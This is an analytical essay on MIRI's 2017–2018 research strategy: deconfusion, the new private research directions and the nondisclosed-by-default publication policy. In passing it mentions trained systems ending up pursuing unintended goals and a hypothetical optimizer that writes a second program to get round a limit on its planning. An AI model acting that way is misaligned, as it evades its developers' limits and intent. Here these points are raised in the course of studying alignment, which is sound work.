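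In his November 2018 update, Soares gave a more fundamental reason for avoiding work on existing systems. He argued that even if their robustness improved greatly, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". He was contrasting MIRI's work with attempts to improve measured robustness, whereas AAMLS was more theoretical. But his objection also applies to AAMLS, which was based on the assumption that future systems would work much like present ones. If nobody can make such systems safe, finishing research on them early has little value. MIRI therefore wanted an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the start.

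These reasons remove the contradiction. In the example, they imply that Project A is worth less than 1. If it is worth 0.8, its expected value after the large shift is 0.64, which is still below B's 0.7. MIRI could consistently believe that AGI would probably resemble machine learning and that MIRI could contribute more by trying to change that outcome.

But neither reason comes from shorter timelines. Whether a problem is tractable for a particular team doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and MIRI had already voiced similar doubts about opaque systems in its autumn 2016 appeal. Shorter timelines make the alternative harder to defend, because someone has to invent it, develop it until it is useful for building AGI, and persuade the leading developers to adopt it before those developers build AGI with their existing methods.

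Soares wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. He regarded short timelines as plausible, but MIRI put much of its new effort into research that would be most useful if timelines turned out to be longer. The new program did fit the wish for earlier results in one respect, since Soares thought engineers could speed it up in a way they couldn't speed up Agent Foundations.

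MIRI could have given a better defence than either of these. In a footnote to the 2016 appeal, Soares wrote that the wider research community was probably better suited to making alignable designs sufficiently aligned, while MIRI would concentrate on getting developers to use such designs in the first place. If large laboratories were going to study machine learning safety anyway, a few more people at MIRI would add little there but might add more on a question that almost nobody else was working on. This argument holds even with short timelines, provided the neglected question has some chance of being answered in time. However, MIRI didn't give it as the reason for reducing AAMLS.

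### The strategic background of December 2017

The fundraising post that MIRI (2017) published that December explains how it expected this research to help. MIRI began with a good outcome, asked how it was likeliest to come about, and asked the same question of each answer until it reached something people could do at the time. The result was a chain of eight steps, which runs backwards from the distant future:

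1. **A good long-run future.** Humanity works out what the best future would be for all sentient beings and brings it about. Nobody knows enough yet to say what this involves, so anyone who rushed to settle it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. **A stable period.** People first need time to improve their knowledge and judgement, and perhaps to solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI.
3. **An end to the acute risk.** They can't take that time while AGI might cause an existential catastrophe within decades, so someone has to end the immediate danger.
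4. **A technology that ends it.** MIRI thought several future technologies could do this, but it named none.
5. **AGI that carries out limited tasks.** AGI systems develop the technology by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job.
6. **Minimal aligned AGI.** Someone builds an aligned system with only the capabilities those tasks require.
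7. **A careful leader that understands its system.** An "operationally adequate" project is ahead of its competitors, and its developers know in detail how their system solves problems.
8. **Understandable designs.** Before that, leading researchers deliberately steer towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI aimed its own research at the last of these. It wanted to clear up its confusion about reasoning and decision-making, find out which approaches to AGI would be easier to align, and share what it learned with developers. The post warned that most approaches could not be aligned after the fact "without long, multi-year delays".

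"Minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" refers to the system's capabilities, not to how well it is aligned, and MIRI added a note to the post to make this clear. Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's communication, explained that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it as few capabilities as possible. MIRI expected every additional capability to make alignment considerably harder. For instance, a system that only has to solve a few engineering problems needn't understand politics or decide what is good for humanity, so its developers have less to get right.

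This plan conflicts most directly with existing machine learning by requiring developers to understand their system. MIRI wanted them to be able to say which problem each part of the system was working on and how all the parts interacted. It also wanted them to state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that the system was safe, and to make only changes that left it understandable. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. Gradient descent produces a network that performs well on its training examples, but it doesn't provide such an explanation.

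As an organisation, an operationally adequate project also needed strong operational security, so that outsiders couldn't steal its work, and "research closure", the ability to keep its discoveries from spreading. Its leaders had to be trustworthy and committed to the common good. It needed enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, and a security mindset, which means looking for hidden assumptions that could make a design fail instead of only guarding against known dangers. Finally, it needed a big enough lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. The version that MIRI posted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the same conditions but uses the term "strategically adequate".

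*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gave the fuller account. Yudkowsky drafted it in 2017, but it came out only on 30 May 2022, nearly unchanged, because MIRI had never managed a rewrite it was happy with. The six dimensions are trustworthy command, research closure, operational security, commitment to the common good, alignment mindset and resources. They mostly concern who controls a project and what it can keep secret, so a laboratory with excellent safety researchers could still fall short on several. The dimensions also conflict with each other, since closed research is harder for outsiders to check and they have to rely more on the trustworthiness of the project's leaders.

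In December 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions, though it saw various ways that one could. If AGI was coming too soon for many newcomers to matter, an adequate project would probably have to grow out of an existing organisation, and MIRI's contacts might help one to improve. But laboratories competing for researchers and investment had strong reasons to publish and move quickly, and both are hard to combine with closed research and long delays for safety.

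Reasoning backwards from success, as MIRI did, identifies the most likely single route to a good outcome, but that route can still be unlikely and can account for less than half of the total chance of success. Suppose the overall chance of a good outcome is 20%, with MIRI's route contributing 8 percentage points and four other routes contributing 3 points each. MIRI's route is then much more likely than any other, but the others together contribute 12 points. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that other routes were probable enough to deserve some of the world's effort. A small organisation can reasonably specialise in one route, but the case for its choice depends on how the probabilities compare, and MIRI didn't publish them.

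The comparison also depends on timelines. Shorter timelines make it more urgent to steer developers towards better designs, but MIRI's route requires researchers to find an understandable approach to AGI, developers to adopt it, and a careful project to pull ahead while using it. All of this takes time, so an earlier date for AGI should reduce the chance of success on this route more than on one that starts from existing methods. If the 8 points fell to 3 and the other routes lost only half a point each, MIRI's route would still contribute more than any other, but only slightly.

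Yudkowsky later gave up on the plan's central hope, that a careful project could use its lead to end the danger. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said a handful of coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". He blamed this mainly on technical difficulties and thought much better coordination would not be enough to overcome them.

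## The new research directions and the idea of deconfusion

MIRI's plan required a kind of AGI that its developers could understand, and nobody knew how to build one. In 2017 MIRI began a research program to try to find out how. Nate Soares described the program in general terms in a November 2018 update and defended it with an idea he called deconfusion. Other MIRI staff wrote parts of the update, but he endorsed all of it.

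### What deconfusion means

Soares defined deconfusion as, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He thought MIRI's strategy made little sense without this idea. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, also wrote that without it she would find MIRI's efforts "mostly inane".

His main example is infinity. As a 10-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. If infinity were an ordinary number, that would give 8 = 0. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

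In the late 19th century Georg Cantor cleared this up by defining two collections as the same size when their members can pair off with none left over. Adding eight apples to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on does not make the collection any bigger, because the apples can pair with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on forever, with nothing left over. But taking infinitely many numbers away can leave any amount. Taking away all of them leaves none, taking away those above 8 leaves eight, and taking away the even ones leaves infinitely many. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, so the step that led to 8 = 0 is not allowed.

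By the age of 20, Soares could think clearly about infinity because he had learned the concepts, although he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor. He concluded that one person can pass their deconfusion on to others.

Soares also used the history of electromagnetism as an example. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could only convey through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, as Soares told it, reduced it to three lines of equations. In fact, Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside and others took about two more decades to produce the short modern version. Faraday also understood enough to build an electric motor and a generator, so his thinking was not nonsense in the way that 8 = 0 is. This example is mostly about making knowledge easier to pass on,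 whereas the infinity example is about removing a contradiction.

MIRI's own best example was logical induction, its 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Soares said that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities sensibly, even in principle, and now they could. He said this advance excited him, not any particular algorithm or theorem in the paper. He called the advance a clue about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, which matters because AI systems may reason in a similar way.

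Deconfusion usually comes before solving a problem, because someone has to state the problem properly. A theorem can be a sign of deconfusion, but people can prove theorems about badly chosen concepts. Engineers can also improve a current system's test scores without understanding it any better. Soares complained that he knew of no AI venue for a paper whose main result is that its authors are less confused, partly because the new understanding tends to sound obvious once stated.

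Soares gave an example of something about alignment that still confused him. Programs like AlphaGo reason only about a game board, so nobody needs to worry about them taking over the world, however much computing power they have. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but he could not say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require knowing the laws of physics, because ancient people did it without knowing them. It might require an internal model that is a small representation of all of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused.

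### The three themes

The most ambitious theme was finding new, transparent foundations for optimization, the search for whatever scores best on some measure. Soares did not expect these foundations to match machine learning in speed or convenience, but they had to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent. He acknowledged that many ways to attempt this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed". When MIRI (2020) reported that the project had largely failed, Soares described the private research that had most excited him in nearly the same terms as this theme.

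This goal goes beyond deconfusion. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated several arguments that people had made for MIRI's older mathematical research. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict how an AI system x will act:

- **Deconfusion:** clearer thinking about minds and agents helps with alignment, even if it never produces an exact theory.
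- **Precise specification:** an exact theory makes it possible to build at least one advanced system that people understand, or ∃x P(x).
- **Prediction:** an exact theory makes it possible to understand every such system, including ones built by opaque methods, or ∀x P(x).

They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction. A working alternative to gradient descent would be close to precise specification, so MIRI could become much less confused and still fail to develop one.

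MIRI also wanted to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition", without going back to good old-fashioned AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. Those programs are easier to read, but they are bad at tasks like recognising a face. Neural networks do such tasks well, but they spread the work over huge numbers of parameters that mean little individually. MIRI hoped to keep some connection to the kind of processing neural networks do while making it understandable.

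The remaining theme was experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously studied in software. Soares did not name the problems, but in his pitch to job applicants he mentioned the question of whether there is a "loophole-free" way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. For example, if a developer limits how many plans a system may consider, the system might write a second program to consider more plans for it. A good definition of the limit would have to cover that case too.

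All of this involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, and infrastructure for repeating the tests quickly. This was a substantial change for an institute of mathematicians, and MIRI called 2017 a "big transitional year" because it was relying more on programming.

The ideas came separately from Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician at MIRI, and from Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had started the predecessor of this work around 2015, without knowing whether her intuitions would work out. At least one of the new directions drew heavily on approaches that Soares had considered in 2015. That year MIRI was already discussing whether to run several research programs once it could support a larger team. According to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI decided to go ahead with several programs after its view of the strategic situation changed. Shorter timelines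 may therefore help explain why MIRI acted in 2017, but the main ideas were older.

The research also stayed close to Agent Foundations. Soares warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either. While working on the new directions, he solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem from the older agenda. The problem is how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, given that a consistent mathematical system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Publishing the solution would have provided useful evidence that the new work was productive, but MIRI (2019) still listed the paper on it as forthcoming in its review of 2018.

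### Haskell and type theory

MIRI disclosed one concrete technical choice: it wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional programming language, and thought about that code in terms of type theory. Soares attributed this to MIRI's use of high-level abstractions to reason coherently about the systems it built. When it hired the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, MIRI (2018) likewise praised functional programmers for combining theoretical rigour with practical engineering. MIRI didn't explain the connection further, but some features of Haskell suggest why it appealed.

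A type says what kind of data something is, such as a number or a list of names. In Haskell the compiler, which turns the code into a program the computer can run, checks before the program starts that all the types fit together. Functions in Haskell are also pure, meaning that the same input always gives the same output and nothing else changes. If a function needs to read a file or send a message, its type has to say so. A function of type

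Plan → Score

can therefore only calculate a score from a plan. A reader knows that it doesn't contact the internet, without looking at the rest of the code.

Types can reveal even more when they are very general. Suppose a function has to accept a value of any type a and return a value of the same type:

a → a

The function can't add 1 to the value, because the value might be a name, and it can't create a new value, because it has no information about what type of value to create. Unless it crashes or runs forever, it can only return the value it received. A programmer can work out what the function does from a very short description, which is the sort of understanding MIRI wanted for AI systems.

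Type theory extends this idea to mathematical proof. A type can represent a mathematical statement, and a program of that type is a proof of it. Haskell is not strict enough to be a reliable proof checker, but related languages are. Soares told applicants that they would get clear feedback from questions like "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?".

A compiler can confirm that a function turns plans into scores, but not that a high score means the plan is good. The system that mistook a photograph for a sandwich could have had correct types. Anyone can also write a neural network in Haskell, but the type of its parameters would be little more than "a very long list of numbers". Haskell helps people understand the code they write, but not the parameters that gradient descent produces. To benefit fully from the language, MIRI would have needed the new foundations it was looking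 for.

Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details soon, so outsiders saw no algorithm, code or experimental result from the private work. A year later, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his part in the work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing related things. Kmett wrote that he mostly worked "around the edges", supplying software libraries and sometimes helping with a private project. He kept some of his own projects public because they needed more outside feedback.

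### Why MIRI thought the work was urgent

Soares worried that people could build AGI without understanding what they were doing. Evolution produced human intelligence by keeping whatever worked, with no model of the result, so AI researchers might do the same with enough gradient descent. He did not think they could align AGI this way. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting ice cream and video games, and invented birth control. A system trained for one goal might also end up pursuing another. He also thought that the more powerful the optimization, the more precisely researchers needed to aim it, and that existing concepts were too vague for this.

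The history of technology supports the claim that powerful inventions can arrive before anyone understands them well. Faraday built his motor before Maxwell wrote his equations, and engineers built steam engines for about a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. But engineers also made steam engines safer by learning from boiler explosions, mostly without a complete theory. Concluding that alignment needs clear concepts first also requires believing that a badly aligned AGI would leave no chance to learn from the accident. MIRI believed this, but many people who accept the rest of the argument don't.

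The comparison with evolution is also weaker than it looks. It shows that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want something else, but AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a system's internals and change their methods when they get the wrong result. Soares doubted that they could do this well enough with opaque systems.

### What happens if the steps must come in order

Soares also believed that some confusions can't be resolved until people have resolved others. This makes starting early important but limits how much extra researchers can help. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the general principle that more people speed up research only if they can divide it into different useful tasks, because two teams that produce the same design are worth little more than one.

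Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment requires four clarifications, each depending on the one before and taking at least four years however many people work on it. It then requires another 120 person-years of work that people can share. If n researchers do the shared work, the total time in years is

T = 16 + 120/n

Ten researchers would need 28 years to finish, twenty would need 22, and forty would need 19. No number of researchers could finish in less than 16 years, so if AGI arrived in 15, hiring would not be enough, and MIRI would have needed a different plan or an earlier start. In this example, shorter timelines make further hiring more valuable up to a point, beyond which it is useless.

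MIRI nevertheless wanted to hire engineers to speed up the new program. Hiring could help even if the steps have to come in a fixed order, because each step may not take a fixed amount of time. If one researcher has a 10% chance each year of finding the next clarification, the average wait is ten years. If ten such researchers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the average wait falls to about a year and a half. Engineers could also shorten each step by building experiments faster.

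How much adding researchers helps therefore depends on what slows each step. Extra people help a lot if the field needs to try many different ideas, but much less if someone has to spend years on a problem before understanding it, or if the new people all follow the same mistaken idea. MIRI's examples suggest that extra people would help less, because Soares believed that deconfusion often comes from relatively small communities. He did not estimate how many steps remained or how long each might take.

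More people could still be useful if they worked separately. When Bensinger (2018) shared the update on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a reader named John Maxwell compared alignment to a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software independently and the final system goes with the majority. Several alignment teams might not finish any sooner, but they would be less likely to all overlook the same fatal flaw, though only if they don't share their basic assumptions.

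### Technical objections

Maxwell supported the goal of deconfusion but thought MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimization". In machine learning, the word usually means finding the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought these were very different problems with different kinds of solution. They differ in type, since the first takes a scoring function and returns the best input, while the second takes a series of observations and returns actions.

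Maxwell had noticed a real ambiguity, but it doesn't undermine the warning he quoted. Soares was saying that training a system to optimize for X may not produce a system that itself optimizes for X, which only makes sense if the two kinds of optimization are different. The ambiguity is more of a problem for the new foundations. A more transparent way to search for good parameters would not necessarily explain what the resulting agent was trying to do, so MIRI would have needed progress on both the search and the agent. Nobody from MIRI replied to Maxwell in the thread, but the following year MIRI highlighted a forthcoming paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization", by two of its researchers and interns with outside collaborators. The paper gives separate names to the training process and to any optimizer that arises inside the trained system.

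Charlie Steiner, another reader of Bensinger's post, doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be simple, because a program that recognises cats has to contain a lot of information about what cats look like, however it is made. He suggested that designers might at least organise the complexity into reusable pieces small enough for a person to think about, with few connections between them. But he pointed out that some very successful neural networks work well because they don't divide the job into such pieces.

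MIRI didn't answer this either. It could have replied that developers don't need to understand every detail of how a system recognises cats, as long as they understand how it chooses its goals and plans. That reply would fit MIRI's search for parts of cognition that people can understand, but it fits less well with the search for something as widely applicable as gradient descent, because a general method would have to handle the complicated parts too.

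Rice and Manheim's other collected objections were mainly about Agent Foundations, but they also apply to the new program if it was attacking the same sort of problem, as Soares claimed. Richard Ngo argued that research on the safety of machine learning also reduces confusion, and that cognitive psychology might too, so MIRI's approach may not be the best one. Rohin Shah thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support the further layers of theory and engineering that a safe system would need. Paul Christiano suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details, in which case there may be no elegant theory to find. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy thought that even an exact theory might be too demanding to use. He pointed to AIXI and Solomonoff induction, idealised mathematical models of an agent and a learner, which don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

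MIRI had a partial answer. Its researcher Abram Demski, whom Rice and Manheim quote, did not believe there was a single true theory of rationality. He worked on these questions because he was still confused, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused about intelligence and agency. This is a reasonable reply to Christiano, because people can become less confused about something messy. It doesn't answer Shah or Dewey, who doubted that the understanding would be usable. Their objections matter more for the new program than for Agent Foundations, because MIRI now wanted to build something that worked.

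### How anyone could recognise deconfusion

People can feel that a subject has become clear when it hasn't. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in an invisible fluid that filled space. The theory was elegant, and physicists worked on it for years. It inspired good mathematics about knots but was wrong about atoms. Soares chose only examples in which the intuitions proved right, so they don't show how often researchers with similar confidence were mistaken.

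He wrote that the deconfusion his results "allegedly reflect" had to be judged mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He expected most outsiders to see the work as academically interesting but of no practical use. He also said that MIRI had long-term models for judging which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not list the achievements. Even a short list without technical details would have given donors and other researchers something to check later.

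His account does suggest one test of whether deconfusion can be passed between people, which is whether newcomers who learn the new concepts stop making the old mistakes. He thought this had happened with AI risk, where arguments that went in circles in 1998 had become clear enough for a 14-year-old to learn from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He also claimed that concern about AI spread among machine learning researchers only after its supporters had clarified their ideas. The timing is weak evidence for this, because machine learning had also improved enormously by then, which would have made people take AI risk more seriously anyway.

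*The Plan*, an essay on alignment research, suggests a more demanding standard by comparing alignment with putting satellites into orbit. Satellite engineers generally know the main subproblems, which approximations are safe and what needs attention, and they are fairly confident that the same approach will work for new missions. Logical induction meets only part of this standard, because it gives researchers a precise question and an answer that anyone can check but doesn't show them which details of a real AI system they can safely ignore.

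## What "nondisclosed by default" meant and what it cost

Outsiders could assess logical induction because MIRI had published its definitions and proofs. In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI would stop publishing most of its research, which was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI "unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, which MIRI would usually make because it expected a specific safety benefit.

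### The rule and how MIRI came to it

The rule mattered most for results that nobody had time to think about. Suppose MIRI's researchers get twenty results in a year and have time to consider carefully whether to publish five of them. MIRI's rule keeps the other fifteen private, whereas a policy of publishing by default would release them unexamined. Reviewing every result case by case would leave none unexamined, but the researchers would have to find time to consider all twenty.

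MIRI still told the public that the new program existed, who had started it and which programming language it used, and it went on publishing some of its mathematics. It also made exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined as a researcher, he and MIRI agreed that his work would stay public by default.

MIRI had no set period after which it would publish its findings. Soares expected them to reach the outside world eventually, since otherwise they could not affect how anyone built AI, but he warned of "potentially very long delays". Even then, MIRI wanted the option of sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups, or with groups strongly committed to security and the common good, instead of publishing it.

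MIRI had taken a smaller step in April 2017, when it said its new exploratory research would stay private at least through late 2017. It planned to review that autumn how much effort to put into this research and whether to make any of the projects public. In the same post, MIRI said all research groups should weigh, case by case, the harms and benefits of publishing anything that might bring AGI closer, and when in doubt keep it private unless they had strong reasons to share it.

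The November 2018 rule went further, making most of MIRI's research private by default. MIRI later wrote that it had been "increasingly adopting" nondisclosure since early 2017, so the change was more gradual than the two announcements suggest. The autumn review evidently did not lead MIRI to publish the exploratory work, whose technical details were still private a year later.

*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. AI researchers routinely posted their papers online for free before peer review, so MIRI was breaking a strong custom. But companies had always kept some of their research private, and MIRI had done private work before.

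Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful, if only because it would give the community data about the consequences. OpenAI wrote in its own charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Outsiders could count MIRI's papers but couldn't tell whether its private research had become faster, so they could see only part of the data Clark wanted.

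### What stayed public

MIRI's biggest publication of 2018 on Agent Foundations was "Embedded Agency", an introduction to the research by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Standard models of decision-making treat an agent rather like someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, sends in moves through a controller, and could in principle know everything about the game. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, and Garrabrant and Demski sorted the resulting problems into four groups:

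- **Decision theory:** how an agent should compare its options when its own decision-making is part of the world it is trying to predict.
- **Embedded world-models:** how an agent can represent a world that is larger than itself and contains it.
- **Robust delegation:** how to build a highly capable agent, or a successor to oneself, that will reliably do what one wanted.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to stop the parts of an agent from working towards different goals.

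MIRI listed about thirty public posts and papers for 2018, many of them by interns, contractors and outside associates, and described them as interesting but not groundbreaking. Garrabrant thought the largest result in decision theory was a new version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. In this version, the players are programs that can read each other's code, with a penalty for doing so. A program can avoid the penalty by trusting the other without reading its code, but then the other can cheat safely.

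### Why MIRI expected to work faster

MIRI adopted the rule partly because it feared its results might help others build more powerful AI. Most of Soares's other reasons were about speed. He said he was trying to convey what he believed, not to give an argument that would persuade any rational person.

Writing up research takes time. In April 2017 MIRI acknowledged this but thought the benefits of writing and of the finished papers would often outweigh the time spent. By November 2018 it was encouraging researchers to put explanation second, even in their public work. Soares did not estimate how much time this saved. If researchers spent, for example, a quarter of their time on write-ups, giving them up would raise their research time from 75% to 100%, an increase of a third. They would still get less done if losing readers' comments and the discipline of writing made each hour of research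 more than 25% less productive. Soares himself said that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused.

He also thought half-formed ideas were of little use to most readers. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why MIRI was doing the research. He compared MIRI's current work to Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell had distilled them.

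But Maxwell needed Faraday's journals. Notes that are useless to almost everyone can be extremely valuable to one reader, and the writer may not know who that reader is. Faraday lacked the mathematics to make his ideas clear, so if he had waited until they were, he might never have shared them. MIRI was in effect hoping to produce its own Maxwell. Soares acknowledged that a few outsiders cared about the same problems and that not collaborating with them was a real loss. He invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

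Soares's most distinctive reason for the policy was psychological. MIRI's researchers believed that an idea about alignment might turn out, five or ten years later, to help with capabilities. When they worked in public, they felt they had to judge this risk before sharing an idea even with colleagues. That took a lot of effort, so many of them avoided such ideas altogether. Soares thought the avoided ideas might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. If privacy was the default, researchers could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and judge the risk only when someone wanted to publish it.

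Soares also gave focus as a reason, though not a major one by itself. He observed that early scientific work has often come from people who were solitary or lived far from their colleagues, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating new ideas into other people's language. Many startup founders had also described the benefits of working in "stealth mode", without publicity. These examples again leave out the failures, and a startup in stealth mode will at least find out from its customers if it was wrong.

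Soares put MIRI's hurry first in his short list of reasons for the rule. Any research group would like to work faster, though, so these reasons don't depend on short timelines. Short timelines would reduce some of the losses from not publishing, because the benefits of publishing come slowly. Other researchers have to read a paper and build on it, and students need years of training before they can contribute. But less time also makes it riskier to hold results back, and Soares acknowledged that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to use it.

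### The evidence from closed retreats

MIRI's main evidence came from "closed" retreats and research rooms. Participants knew that nothing they said would be shared, except perhaps after a long and irritating process and with everyone's active support. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming sessions "extend further and wider".

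These reports are decent evidence that the researchers had felt inhibited, since people can usually notice this about themselves, but much weaker evidence that closed research produces better results. Soares did not say how many people had reported the effect or whether anyone had found the opposite, and he gave no example of a result from a closed session. A retreat also takes people away from their ordinary work and lets them spend days discussing one subject, which might free up their thinking even if they published everything afterwards. MIRI could have separated these effects by holding some retreats open and others closed, and asking someone who didn't know which was which to compare the ideas.

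The benefit also depended on researchers already believing that their ideas might be dangerous, since people who don't believe this have no such inhibition to lose. MIRI encouraged its staff to treat many insights near alignment as possibly relevant to capabilities until they had reason to think otherwise, so the rule partly solved a problem that MIRI's own caution had caused. Soares conceded that some of the fears looked "paranoid or silly" on reflection, but he thought the rule helped even then, because it let researchers have an idea before they started worrying about it.

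### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

1. **Recruiting.** MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with outsiders and find out who would make a good colleague.
2. **Other people's progress.** Researchers elsewhere would no longer get useful ideas from MIRI as it had them.
3. **Outside feedback.** Visitors, remote scholars and researchers at other institutions could not comment on work they hadn't seen.
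4. **Funding.** Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
5. **Overhead.** Keeping secrets takes administrative effort and can strain relationships.

He expected workshops, internships and other recruiting to partly offset the first drawback. He was not very worried about the second, because he thought MIRI's early insights helped few people anyway. MIRI would probably bear the other three in full.

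According to Soares, these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the rule years earlier. Before a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, MIRI had seen outreach as more of a strength, and it is hard to persuade people with research they can't read. By 2018 many others were doing outreach, and MIRI had more money, so it could better afford to put off some donors. Soares didn't mention timelines in this explanation. The belief that AGI might come soon gave MIRI a reason to want faster research, but its finances and smaller role in outreach made the rule practical.

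### What the costs looked like from inside

Shlegeris was one of MIRI's main recruiters and spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. When he invited people to question him online in November 2019, he warned that he couldn't answer many questions about his technical work because it wasn't public. He therefore couldn't tell potential applicants much about the research they would be joining.

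Jessica Taylor, who had led the AAMLS agenda, described the secrecy of 2017 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. MIRI told her and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that they had one. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people with similar interests. She learned almost nothing about the secret projects. She also said that shorter timelines had set off a change in people's behavior, including the new secrecy. Her account is some of the most direct evidence that the forecast influenced the secrecy.

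This arrangement would have undercut the advantage that Soares later claimed for privacy. Researchers can hardly benefit from discussing risky ideas with colleagues if they aren't allowed to ask what those colleagues are doing. It also seems stricter than necessary, since an answer like "I can't tell you" would reveal little about a project. But this is the account of one person, who wrote it years later and had disagreed with MIRI about both timelines and security. Practice may also have changed by the time MIRI announced the rule.

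The effect on outside feedback is easier to see in a later project. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares mentored. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), he says that team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit but needed Soares's approval to share his. The project's purpose was to learn how Soares thought, so it was hard to say whose idea anything was. Before sharing an insight, they would have needed a long conversation about which other ideas it came from, which strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

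When they did talk to Shlegeris about the work, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares had also withheld most of his detailed models from the team, because the models were close to insights about capabilities. Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. He argued that a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so a team could work in public until it began to get impressive results, and then go private.

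Kwa partly blamed secrecy, but he also mentioned the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Another member of the team disputed the overall impression Kwa gave. Kwa's project was separate from the 2017 program, but it is an example of the third drawback on Soares's list, because researchers spent months on something that an informed outsider could have criticised much earlier.

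### First responses

When Bensinger shared the announcement on LessWrong, most people who commented on the rule were sympathetic. Ben Pace thought closed-by-default research was a very bad strategy for outreach and building the field, but made sense for an organisation concerned only with research progress. He had been thinking about focus, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that working alone from 1945 to 1948 had taught him to trust his own judgement.

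Grothendieck's story also shows the danger of isolation. In those years he worked out a theory of measure, and later learned that Henri Lebesgue had published much the same theory more than forty years earlier. The experience may well have made him a better mathematician, which was Pace's point, but repeating existing work does less harm to a student than to an organisation that thinks it is running out of time.

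Alex Turner, who was outside MIRI, worried about the same problem. He was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI system does, and he said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI had already learned from some new approach to optimization. He understood MIRI's reasons and thought the rule might be beneficial. Soares had listed wasted duplication among the arguments against releasing results late. His invitation to get in touch only partly helped, because outsiders didn't know when they were repeating private work.

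David Manheim saw a parallel in biosecurity, where researchers avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because doing so might give someone ideas. He agreed that having to separate what one thinks from what one discusses "imposes a real cost". This supports Soares's claim about inhibition, but MIRI's rule let researchers speak more freely only to colleagues. They had to be more careful with everyone else, as Kwa's team later found. The parallel is imperfect because biosecurity researchers mainly fear malicious people, whereas MIRI also worried about well-meaning developers.

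Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI hadn't considered people who were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they were suited to it and to start thinking along the right lines. He suggested that MIRI put material online, even in rough form, once it was confident the material was safe, because dedicated readers would still get something out of it. Publishing rough material answers the complaint that formal papers take too long.

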